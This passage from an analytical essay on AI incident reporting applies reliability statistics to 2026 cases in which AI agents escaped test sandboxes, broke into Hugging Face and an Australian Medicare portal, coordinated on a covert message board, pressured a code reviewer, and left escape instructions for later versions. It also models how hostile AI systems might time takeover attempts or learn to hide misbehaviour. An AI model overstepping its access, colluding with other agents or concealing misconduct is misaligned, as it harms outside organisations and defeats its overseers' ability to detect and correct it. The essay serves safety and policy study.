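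In other industries, mandatory reporting also generally applies to severe harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. Mandatory reporting of severe harm alone leaves out most of the data. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and under 1% did major harm.

Voluntary reporting has worked in American aviation, where NASA's system has received over two million reports since 1975, partly because NASA doesn't regulate airlines and removes names from the reports. A railway scheme built on the same model attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical data, would behave more like the airlines than the railways.

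Loopholes also affect what companies report. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

### Four cases from 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must find and use flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped their network restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran these tests without the instructions, automatic reviewer and classifiers that protect its public products, and without the monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. The remaining safeguard was the isolation of the sandboxes, which failed because the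 agents found unknown flaws in a software service that the sandboxes could reach. Hugging Face's defences failed next. This was a serious incident by any ordinary definition, since agents obtained production credentials and copied four private code repositories.

This coding relies on OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour, but the effectiveness of the safeguards was outside their agreed scope (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Its investigators had improved their monitor using what they learned from the incident, so a good result on these records is weaker evidence of how the monitor would perform in the next one.

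The case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, happened first but became public later. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, says the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. The agent tried to get non-public data from one health agency, where the access controls held, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files.

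This was a serious incident if the harm to prevent is unauthorised access to a government system, which the agent gained, but not if it is the loss of patient records. OpenAI said the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. The portal held no patient records, so the case does not show that the protection around them works.

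Google's Gemini model reportedly gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian-language news report from bzh.life, gives enough detail to class the event as serious if unauthorised access counts as the harm. It doesn't identify the safeguard layers involved, so an analyst can count the breach but can't tell which safeguard to fix. It also doesn't show whether the breach shared a cause with other developers' breaches. If one contractor ran faulty tests for several developers, for example, a database could list its mistake several times as unrelated incidents.

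AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, carried out in July with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. The worst was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to pressure the reviewer. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, and it had no monitor designed to watch the runs live. The human reviewer refused the code. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic afterwards, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

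AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, so this is a near miss in Wei and Heim's sense, although AISI is treating it as a serious incident. The sandbox between the agents and AISI's other systems should count as untested, because no agent tried to break out of it.

| Case | Layers off or missing | Layers that failed | Layers that held | Layers not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Production safeguards, monitoring of model reasoning | Sandbox isolation, Hugging Face's defences | None that prevented the breach | None identified |
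| OpenAI and Medicare | The usual safeguards of public models | The portal's access controls, prompt detection | The first health agency's access controls | Protection of patient records |
| AISI's test runs | Classifiers, limits on internet access, live monitoring | The model's own training to behave safely | Human review of the code | Sandbox around AISI's other systems |

### Shared causes in the four cases

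At Hugging Face, a single choice about how to run the tests removed several layers of safeguards before any agent acted. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents, in separate sandboxes, used the same unsanctioned message board, and that 700 joined the attack. For most purposes, this was one event with a shared cause. Treating it as 700 breaches in 1,200 independent trials would give a falsely precise failure rate of 58%.

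AISI's runs were also connected. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. In a number of runs, an incorrect task description led agents to believe they could succeed only by going outside the task. AISI doesn't think this error explains all of the behavior, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

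OpenAI similarly found that 93% of the ExploitGym tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones none of its models had solved, although these made up only 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Testers remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, and they do so on difficult cybersecurity tasks, which seem to provoke the most attempts to break the rules. Demands are therefore most common where there are the fewest layers. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of a company's sessions are such tests, with one demand in ten sessions and a single layer that misses 10% of demands. The other 99% have one demand in 10,000 sessions and three layers that together miss 0.1%. A million sessions would then produce about 100 incidents, nearly all from the tests. An analyst who multiplied the average demand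 rate by the average failure probability would expect about two.

### Ten runs out of 122

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, a 95% interval would be roughly 4% to 15%, but they are linked, so the true uncertainty is larger. Even a perfectly measured rate would not be the chance that an AI agent does such things in ordinary use.

The rate in use is an average over all the settings in which people run agents:

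rate in use = sum over settings of (share of sessions in the setting × chance of an unsanctioned action in it)

AISI measured the second factor on a hard hacking task, with internet access and with classifiers turned off. It says these conditions do not reflect how developers offer the models to the public. Knowing what share of public sessions had similar conditions would still leave the probabilities in every other setting unknown.

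After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. That reduction can't be applied to AISI's 8.2% figure, because OpenAI was testing its own models on a different task.

The overall rate also depends on how AISI divided its runs between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (about 3%), and the other five models in none of their combined 44.

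Information Age reports that OpenAI's retrospective review spanned "billions" of test and training runs, and its article *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* says the company has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. That is roughly one organisation per ten million runs or fewer, about a millionth of AISI's rate. The two figures are compatible because AISI's covers a few runs of a provocative test, while OpenAI's covers a huge mixture of runs, many of which may never have had a chance to reach an outside system. OpenAI's figure also counts organisations instead of runs, and the review was still finding cases.

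AISI's rate can help someone plan another test under the same conditions. At 8.2% per run, 20 more independent runs would have an 82% chance of at least one unsanctioned action, which is high enough to justify changing the conditions.

### Events that nobody noticed or reported

An event enters a public record only if somebody notices and reports it. Suppose developers notice half of all partial failures and report 40% of those. The record would contain a fifth of the total, so an analyst would have to multiply the recorded count by five to estimate the total. This correction assumes that the unrecorded failures resemble the recorded ones.

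The Medicare breach shows both steps. During the retrospective review, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed the agency in charge of the portal on 10 September, but the agency's staff did not see the message until the next day. OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without that email. Australia's investigation will also examine why government systems failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

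In another case, people knew about an incident and did not report it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took over a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, where outside researchers later found about 17,000 posts. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, writes that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI has promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour. News reports quoted in the Australian documents give deadlines of six business days for incidents that are "ready for disclosure" and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. The framework's effect will depend on how soon OpenAI decides that an incident belongs in one of these groups.

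A second list of events would help to estimate how many are missing from the developers' lists. Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If many victims searched independently, researchers could use capture–recapture to estimate the total number of events from the overlap between the victims' lists and the developers'. The two lists are no longer independent once a developer has told a victim where to look.

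### When the failure rate keeps changing

The gamma model assumed a constant failure rate λ. If the rate is λ(t) at time t, the expected number of failures by then is the accumulated rate

Λ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du

For a constant rate this is simply λt. As long as failures remain independent of each other, the number of failures by time t still has a Poisson distribution, now with mean Λ(t). So the survival function for k layers keeps its form, with Λ(t) in place of λt:

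S_k(t) = e^(−Λ(t)) [1 + Λ(t) + Λ(t)²/2! + … + Λ(t)^(k − 1)/(k − 1)!]

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three failures are needed for an incident and that the rate starts at one a year and doubles every four months. Then λ(t) = 2^(3t), with t in years, and

Λ(t) = (2^(3t) − 1)/(3 ln 2)

After one year this is 7/2.08, or 3.4 expected failures instead of one.

| Time since the start | Expected failures | Chance of an incident by then | Chance if the rate stayed at one a year |
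|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.3 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 0.9 | 5.9% | 1.4% |
| 9 months | 1.8 | 27% | 4.1% |
| 1 year | 3.4 | 65% | 8.0% |

The median wait for an incident falls from 32 months to 11, but the company would be unlikely to notice the change early on. The probability of recording no failures in the first four months is 62% with the growing rate and 72% with the constant one. The company may already have had the incident by the time the growth is clear from the log.

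The formula allows the rate to depend on the date but not on earlier failures, and AI training can violate this condition. According to its technical report, OpenAI trained the model behind the Hugging Face breach while agents could use an earlier message board and had unintended internet access. After OpenAI rebuilt the service, agents running that model found a new way to communicate. A failure during training can therefore make later attempts more likely, even after engineers repair the layer that failed.

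### Why a count of incidents rises

The number of partial failures in a log over some period is a product of three quantities:

recorded failures = exposure × failures per unit of exposure × chance that a failure enters the log

Suppose a company records 10 failures one year and 90 the next. Its use of agents has doubled, its newer model causes 50% more failures per session, and better monitoring has raised the chance of recording a failure from 20% to 60%. Together, these changes multiply recorded failures by 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9, while actual failures have only tripled, from 50 to 150.

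The reason for the ninefold rise in reports matters more when failures accumulate. With three layers and no repair, the early risk of an incident rises with the cube of the true failure rate. If better reporting explained the whole rise, the risk would be unchanged. A threefold rise in actual failures makes the risk 27 times higher, and a ninefold rise would make it 729 times higher.

A company can adjust for changes in use by dividing incident counts by exposure, preferably separately for each type of task, because a few impossible tasks can cause most of the incidents. To isolate the effect of capability, it can run old and new models on the same tasks under the same safeguards. The effect of reporting is harder to isolate, but a company that has kept its old logs can search them all again with one detector. OpenAI did this for training runs that contributed to the model behind the Hugging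 Face breach. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and unauthorised messages between agents both became more frequent as training went on. Better detection cannot easily explain these increases if the detector recognised early cases as reliably as late ones.

Analysts should also count events by the date they happened. The Medicare breach happened in June, although the public heard of it in September. A chart by date of announcement would show a surge in late summer, when OpenAI was reviewing old records. A chart by date of occurrence, however, always undercounts the latest months until the reports come in.

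Detection can get worse too. In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) objects that changes the company appears to be making could hamper such investigations in future. If so, the count of detected failures could fall while the actual number rose.

### Poisson models of AI losses

Insurers care about the size of losses as well as their number. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from a standard insurance model called the *compound Poisson process*. Harmful events arrive at a constant rate λ, and each causes a loss Z drawn independently from the same distribution. The total loss by time t is

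X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of events so far. The expected total is λt times the average loss per event. A near miss enters as an event with a loss of zero. Recording more near misses raises λ and lowers the average loss by the same factor, so the expected total stays the same.

Carpenter and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the distribution of Z for advanced AI, and they warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones. A hypothetical company averages four incidents a year, of which 99% cost $10,000 each and 1% cost $100 million each. Its expected loss is about $4 million a year, almost all of it from the expensive incidents, which happen about once in 25 years. There is an 82% chance that a five-year record would include none of them, and the company would then estimate its loss at about $40,000 a year, a hundred times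 too low.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group invent detailed catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A government programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imagined radioactive bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The method can fill gaps in the record, but the probabilities are still judgements, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that it cannot eliminate the deepest uncertainty, which is about harms nobody has imagined.

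### Starting again with each new model

All these estimates assume that future operation will resemble past operation. But developers keep replacing their models, and each new model may make much of the record irrelevant.

The 2026 cases support the objection. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents later escaped. In both cases, the tests had measured how the safeguards performed against weaker models, and a layer's failure probability depends on the capability of the model it has to contain.

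It would be too pessimistic to throw away the whole record whenever the model changes, since the other layers and much of the work may stay the same. An analyst can instead give each old session a weight w between 0 and 1. Suppose a company has run its old model for 100,000 sessions and its new one for 5,000, all without an incident. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the incident rate is

3/(5,000 + 100,000w)

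This is one in 35,000 sessions if the old record counts in full, one in 5,000 if it counts for a tenth, and about one in 1,700 if it counts for nothing. Nothing in the incident log helps to choose between these figures, but a direct comparison of the models would. AISI's runs suggest how much models can differ, with one model taking unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs and five others in none of 44. A company that switched from one of those five to Mythos 5 under AISI's test conditions would be wise to set w close to zero.

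## Whether partial failures come first, and what people do about them

In the gamma model, k − 1 partial failures come before every serious incident, and even with shared causes, only a fraction β of incidents happen without one. Some people expect similar warnings from AI. They think clumsy systems will attempt serious harm and fail before a capable system succeeds, and they call such a failure a *warning shot*. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) makes this case in unusual detail in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, named after a video-game player who charges into battle before his team is ready.

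The argument has four premises. Many AI systems will try to attack. They will misjudge their readiness in unrelated ways, so the most overconfident one will attack long before it can win. People will notice the failed attack and understand what it was. They will then respond in a way that makes later attacks less likely to succeed.

Time pressure is titotal's main reason to expect many attempts. A hostile system cannot prepare forever, because people may discover its plans or a rival system may act first. If hostile systems are rare, warnings from them will be rare too, but people will have many well-behaved systems to help them. titotal also expects warnings from human misuse, because far more people would like to seize a company than rule the world, and seizing a company would take less capable AI.

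### A thousand hostile systems

In titotal's simulation, 1,000 hostile systems are secretly preparing to attack. Each needs ten years' worth of resources to have a good chance of winning, say 80%, but has to estimate how many years it needs. The estimates are normally distributed with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 2, and each system attacks when its estimated time is up. Most of the estimates are roughly right, but the first attack comes from the system with the lowest one, typically at about 3.8 years.

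The lowest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the first attack comes on average at 10 − 2 × 3.24, or 3.5 years. With ten systems, the first attack typically comes at 7.5 years and on average at 6.9. It is still almost always premature, because it can be on time only if none of the ten systems underestimates, which has a probability of 1/2¹⁰, or 0.1%. With three systems, that probability rises to one in eight. titotal says an attack at least four years early is equally likely with three systems, but under the stated assumptions its probability is 6.7%, about half as high.

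In another version, developers release the systems one after another over five years. The preparation needed falls from ten years for the earliest systems to one year for the latest, and the estimates become more accurate. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years too early.

The first attack can also come after enough preparation. If releases stretch over 50 years and the preparation needed falls from 100 years to one, a later system finishes preparing and attacks while the early ones are still preparing. If the preparation needed starts at 70 years instead of 100, the first attack is premature again. titotal considers the 50-year case unlikely and presents all the figures as illustrations, not forecasts.

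None of these versions gives the chance that a premature attack fails. By titotal's definition, even an attack made on time fails about one time in five, and an early one might still succeed. A system that attacks after four years of a ten-year preparation will probably lose, but it is much less clear that it would lose after eight or nine years.

### Copies that make the same mistake

The simulation draws each estimate independently, but a thousand copies of one model would have the same training and might share its errors. To include this, split each system's error into a part common to all the systems and a part of its own:

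estimate = 10 + 2 × [√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × ε]

Z is the shared error and ε is the system's own, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ρ is the correlation between any two estimates. Each estimate taken alone has the same distribution as before. But only the private errors separate the most overconfident system from the rest, so with 1,000 systems the average first attack comes at

10 − 2 × 3.24 × √(1 − ρ)

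At ρ = 0.9 this is about 8 years instead of 3.5.

| Systems | Correlation | Average first attack | Chance it is not premature | Chance it is at least four years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 3.5 years | practically none | practically certain |
| 10 | 0 | 6.9 years | 0.1% | 21% |
| 3 | 0 | 8.3 years | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 5.4 years | 0.1% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 8.0 years | 14% | 15% |
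| 1,000 | 0.99 | 9.4 years | 37% | 5% |

A thousand systems with a correlation of 0.9 give about as much warning as three or four independent ones, and in one in seven cases the first attack is not premature. Even a million such systems would bring the average first attack forward only to 6.9 years, the same as ten independent systems would.

People would also have less time to respond if the systems' estimates were correlated. With independent estimates, the typical system attacks about 6.5 years after the first one. With a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the gap is two years, because the same error makes them all attack earlier or later.

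Nobody has measured how closely such estimates would agree, so 0.9 is only an assumption. Copies that work in different companies see different evidence, which would lower the correlation. titotal counts successive versions of a model as separate systems, and their errors may differ more than those of copies. At a moderate correlation of 0.5, the first attack would still almost certainly be premature, so the argument fails only if the systems are very alike or there are very few of them.

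### Systems that allow for their own optimism

A system clever enough to plan an attack might also realise that whoever attacks first has probably been too optimistic. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If several well-meaning agents can each start a project alone, and each follows its own judgement, someone will start it more often than is best for everyone. Armstrong (2016) gives the example of spraying sulphates into the stratosphere to cool the planet. Any country could afford this, so the one with the most optimistic estimate of the benefits would probably go ahead. Armstrong's remedy is for each country to lower its estimate, as a careful bidder in an auction does.

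*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* calculates how much difference such a correction makes. In one example, 15 people each decide whether to publish a risky paper. Each forms a private impression of whether it would do good, and these impressions are right 75% of the time. If everyone with a favourable impression published, a harmful paper would come out 99% of the time. But a careful person reasons that their decision matters only if nobody else publishes, which suggests that the others think the paper is harmful. When everyone reasons this way, in equilibrium someone with a favourable impression publishes only about 15% of the time, and a harmful paper comes out about 43% of the time.

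Hostile AI systems could reason the same way. One that planned to attack in year four could take the absence of earlier attacks as a sign that its estimate was too low. But the people in the example all want the same outcome, whereas a hostile system with its own goals may lose everything if a rival wins first. titotal adds that a reckless system might attack with a one-in-a-million chance of winning if it valued victory highly enough. The warning would disappear only if nearly every system were careful. If 990 of the 1,000 systems waited indefinitely and ten followed their own independent estimates, the first attack would still come after 6.9 years on average. If the systems are copies of one model, however, it is likely that either all of them or none of them will be cautious.

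Systems might also cooperate and wait until they were jointly ready. titotal doubts that very different systems could trust one another, since any of them might be irrational or gain by betraying the plot. This objection is weaker for copies of the same system, and hundreds of agents cooperated without permission in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### Whether anyone notices

In titotal's model, an attack reveals the attacker, but the Hugging Face attack did so only after a delay. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that the agents set up a covert message board on 7 July 2026, and that OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, when different agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. By then Hugging Face had locked the intruders out and announced the breach. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters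 report that OpenAI noticed only after somebody had notified the FBI. A victim with a good security team can therefore raise the alarm when a developer doesn't, but not every partial failure has such a victim.

AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* is more hopeful about the 2026 incidents. It argues that rogue behaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were poor at hiding what they had done. It counts this as evidence for its "continuity hypothesis", that dangerous behaviour shows itself before it becomes catastrophic. The incidents do support the claim that some failures come early and are visible. They are weaker evidence that agents in general are bad at hiding, because agents that hid well would not appear among the known cases.

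The essay that MIRI published raises the concern that training may make hiding more common by turning evident failures into latent ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 100 ways of misbehaving and its developer can detect 90 of them. Training eliminates 72 of the 90 and teaches the model to conceal the other 18. The total falls from 100 to 28, which is an improvement, but the number that the developer cannot detect rises from 10 to 28. Detected misbehaviour falls to zero, so a developer who tracked only that would conclude that the problem had gone away.

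People may also see the harm without recognising its cause. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, considers such confusion the normal outcome.

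Poor visibility matters more when the systems are alike. Suppose people recognise only 1% of failed attacks as attacks, and a failed attack does not stop the other systems. If 1,000 systems make independent estimates, about 500 attack too early, and the chance that people recognise none of these attacks is 0.7%. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the average number of premature attacks is still 500, but sometimes there are very few, so the chance that people recognise none rises to about 31%.

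### How a response changes the rate

A warning lowers the risk only if people do something useful about it. A simple extension of the gamma model can represent this. Let each partial failure multiply the rate of later failures by r. If people learn from failures, r is below 1, and if failures make them complacent, r is above 1. The mean time to the k-th failure becomes

(1/λ) × [1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(k − 1)]

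The table uses three layers and a starting rate of one failure a year. All its numbers are invented.

| Response to each failure | Mean time to the incident | Chance in the first year | Chance within five years | Mean time with ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate halves (r = 0.5) | 7 years | 1.4% | 40% | 1,023 years |
| No change (r = 1) | 3 years | 8.0% | 87.5% | 10 years |
| The rate rises by a fifth (r = 1.2) | 2.5 years | 12.0% | 93% | 5 years |

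With three layers, learning lengthens the mean time to a serious incident far more than mild complacency shortens it. Complacency matters much more with more layers, because it makes each new layer add less time than the one before. If each failure raises the rate by 20% (r = 1.2), the mean can never exceed six years, however many layers the company adds. If each failure halves the rate, every extra layer roughly doubles the mean.

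The gain from learning depends on how many partial failures people notice. If they notice only half and halve the rate after each one they notice, the mean is 4.75 years instead of 7. The gain also depends on what they fix. When failures come from 50 equally common faults and engineers repair only the one they saw, r is 0.98 and the mean rises from 3 years to just 3.06. To halve the rate, they would need to find a cause shared by half of the failures.

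When every demand tests the layers afresh, near misses are much more common, so even a tiny response to each one adds up. In the earlier example with 270 near misses per incident, the mean wait was 42 years. If each near miss lowered the rate of later demands by 0.2%, the mean wait would rise to 91 years. If each raised that rate by 0.2%, perhaps because managers gave the agent more work after every harmless outcome, the mean wait would fall to 27 years.

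### Normalised deviance

Sceptics of warning shots think that r will often be close to 1 or above it. *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, by the essayist Gwern, calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happens, so anyone who doubts the danger can treat the event as a minor bug. Some people take the many near misses of the Cold War as evidence that nuclear war was never likely. People who say they will worry once there has been a warning shot are therefore making a circular promise, because they will count an event as a warning shot only if it convinces them.

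Gwern explains this by *normalisation of deviance*, in which people get used to departures from safe practice because nothing bad follows. Investigators of a plane crash or a factory explosion usually find a series of earlier warnings that each passed without disaster. Staff who had reasons to ignore the warnings concluded that the danger was exaggerated. Gwern sees the same pattern in reactions to Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. People found the threats funny and made memes about them because the chatbot could not carry them out. Microsoft patched the behaviour without fixing its underlying cause.

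In the model where failures accumulate, people are wrong to take a harmless partial failure as reassurance, because it leaves fewer working layers. Accident reports establish that this normalisation happens, but they cannot show how often. Suppose a company acts on nine warnings out of ten and so prevents the accidents they pointed to. Investigators will find an ignored warning before every accident that still happens, even though the company ignored only one warning in ten.

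*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a different reason for doubt. When the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. They changed the design, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. The supplement argues that AI developers cannot trace a model's misbehaviour in this way, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. In terms of the response model, they can see the failure but do not know how to make r small.

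The supplement also states that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots". On this view, a failed attack will come from a much weaker system, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it. After an AI-assisted bioweapon attack, for example, developers might argue that the world needs better AI for defence. The supplement cites COVID-19 as a precedent. Experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as its source, yet by August 2025 research that makes viruses more dangerous was continuing largely unrestricted around the world.

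titotal has precedents for the opposite conclusion. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power for decades despite a fairly low death toll. One laughable attack might make people feel safe, titotal concedes, but a series of increasingly strong ones would not. titotal finds it absurd to suppose that people would survive several attempts to conquer the world and carry on as before. That seems right for attempts on such a scale. It is less convincing for the small failures that would come earlier, and a gradual series is exactly what people get used to.

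Both sides picked their examples, so neither list can be used to estimate a probability. Elmore's account helps explain why reactions vary so much. A warning works when people already know what such an event would mean, recognise it quickly and have a next step in mind. One reply to her essay cites political science research on shocks that briefly make new policy possible. The reply's own example is the release of ChatGPT, which led to a burst of policymaking with little lasting effect.

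### Responses to the July attack

The record before July 2026 supports the sceptics. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists earlier signals that policymakers mostly ignored. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude Code to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several hacking operations. Between December and February, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. In April Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had escaped a sandbox, but the details were deep inside a 244-page document. Only the Mythos case closely resembles what happened in July, since people directed the attacks in the other two.

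The July attack did get a response. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the company and the world, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three intrusions into real companies. 80,000 Hours, which regards loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem, also lists as responses congressional letters, a Senate investigation, a bill to ban superintelligence and a temporary hold on OpenAI's largest planned training run. More than 100 companies signed a cyberdefence pledge with no binding commitments.

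Digital Spirits suggests that this case drew wide attention partly because the developers stressed that it mattered. If so, the response to a partial failure depends on the company with the most to lose from publicity. Developers may have other motives too, and The Indian Express notes scepticism about why rival company heads have suddenly agreed on slowing down.

Letters, bills and pledges show that people reacted, but r depends on whether later failures become rarer for the same amount and kind of use. OpenAI had earlier internal failures, and the July attack still happened. State attorneys general cited reports of internal red flags, including an agent that left future versions of itself instructions for escaping. AI as Normal Technology calls the public reaction "fierce" and says that known control methods would have prevented the breach. It leaves open whether companies will now change,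 and admits to having been too confident that they would take basic precautions.
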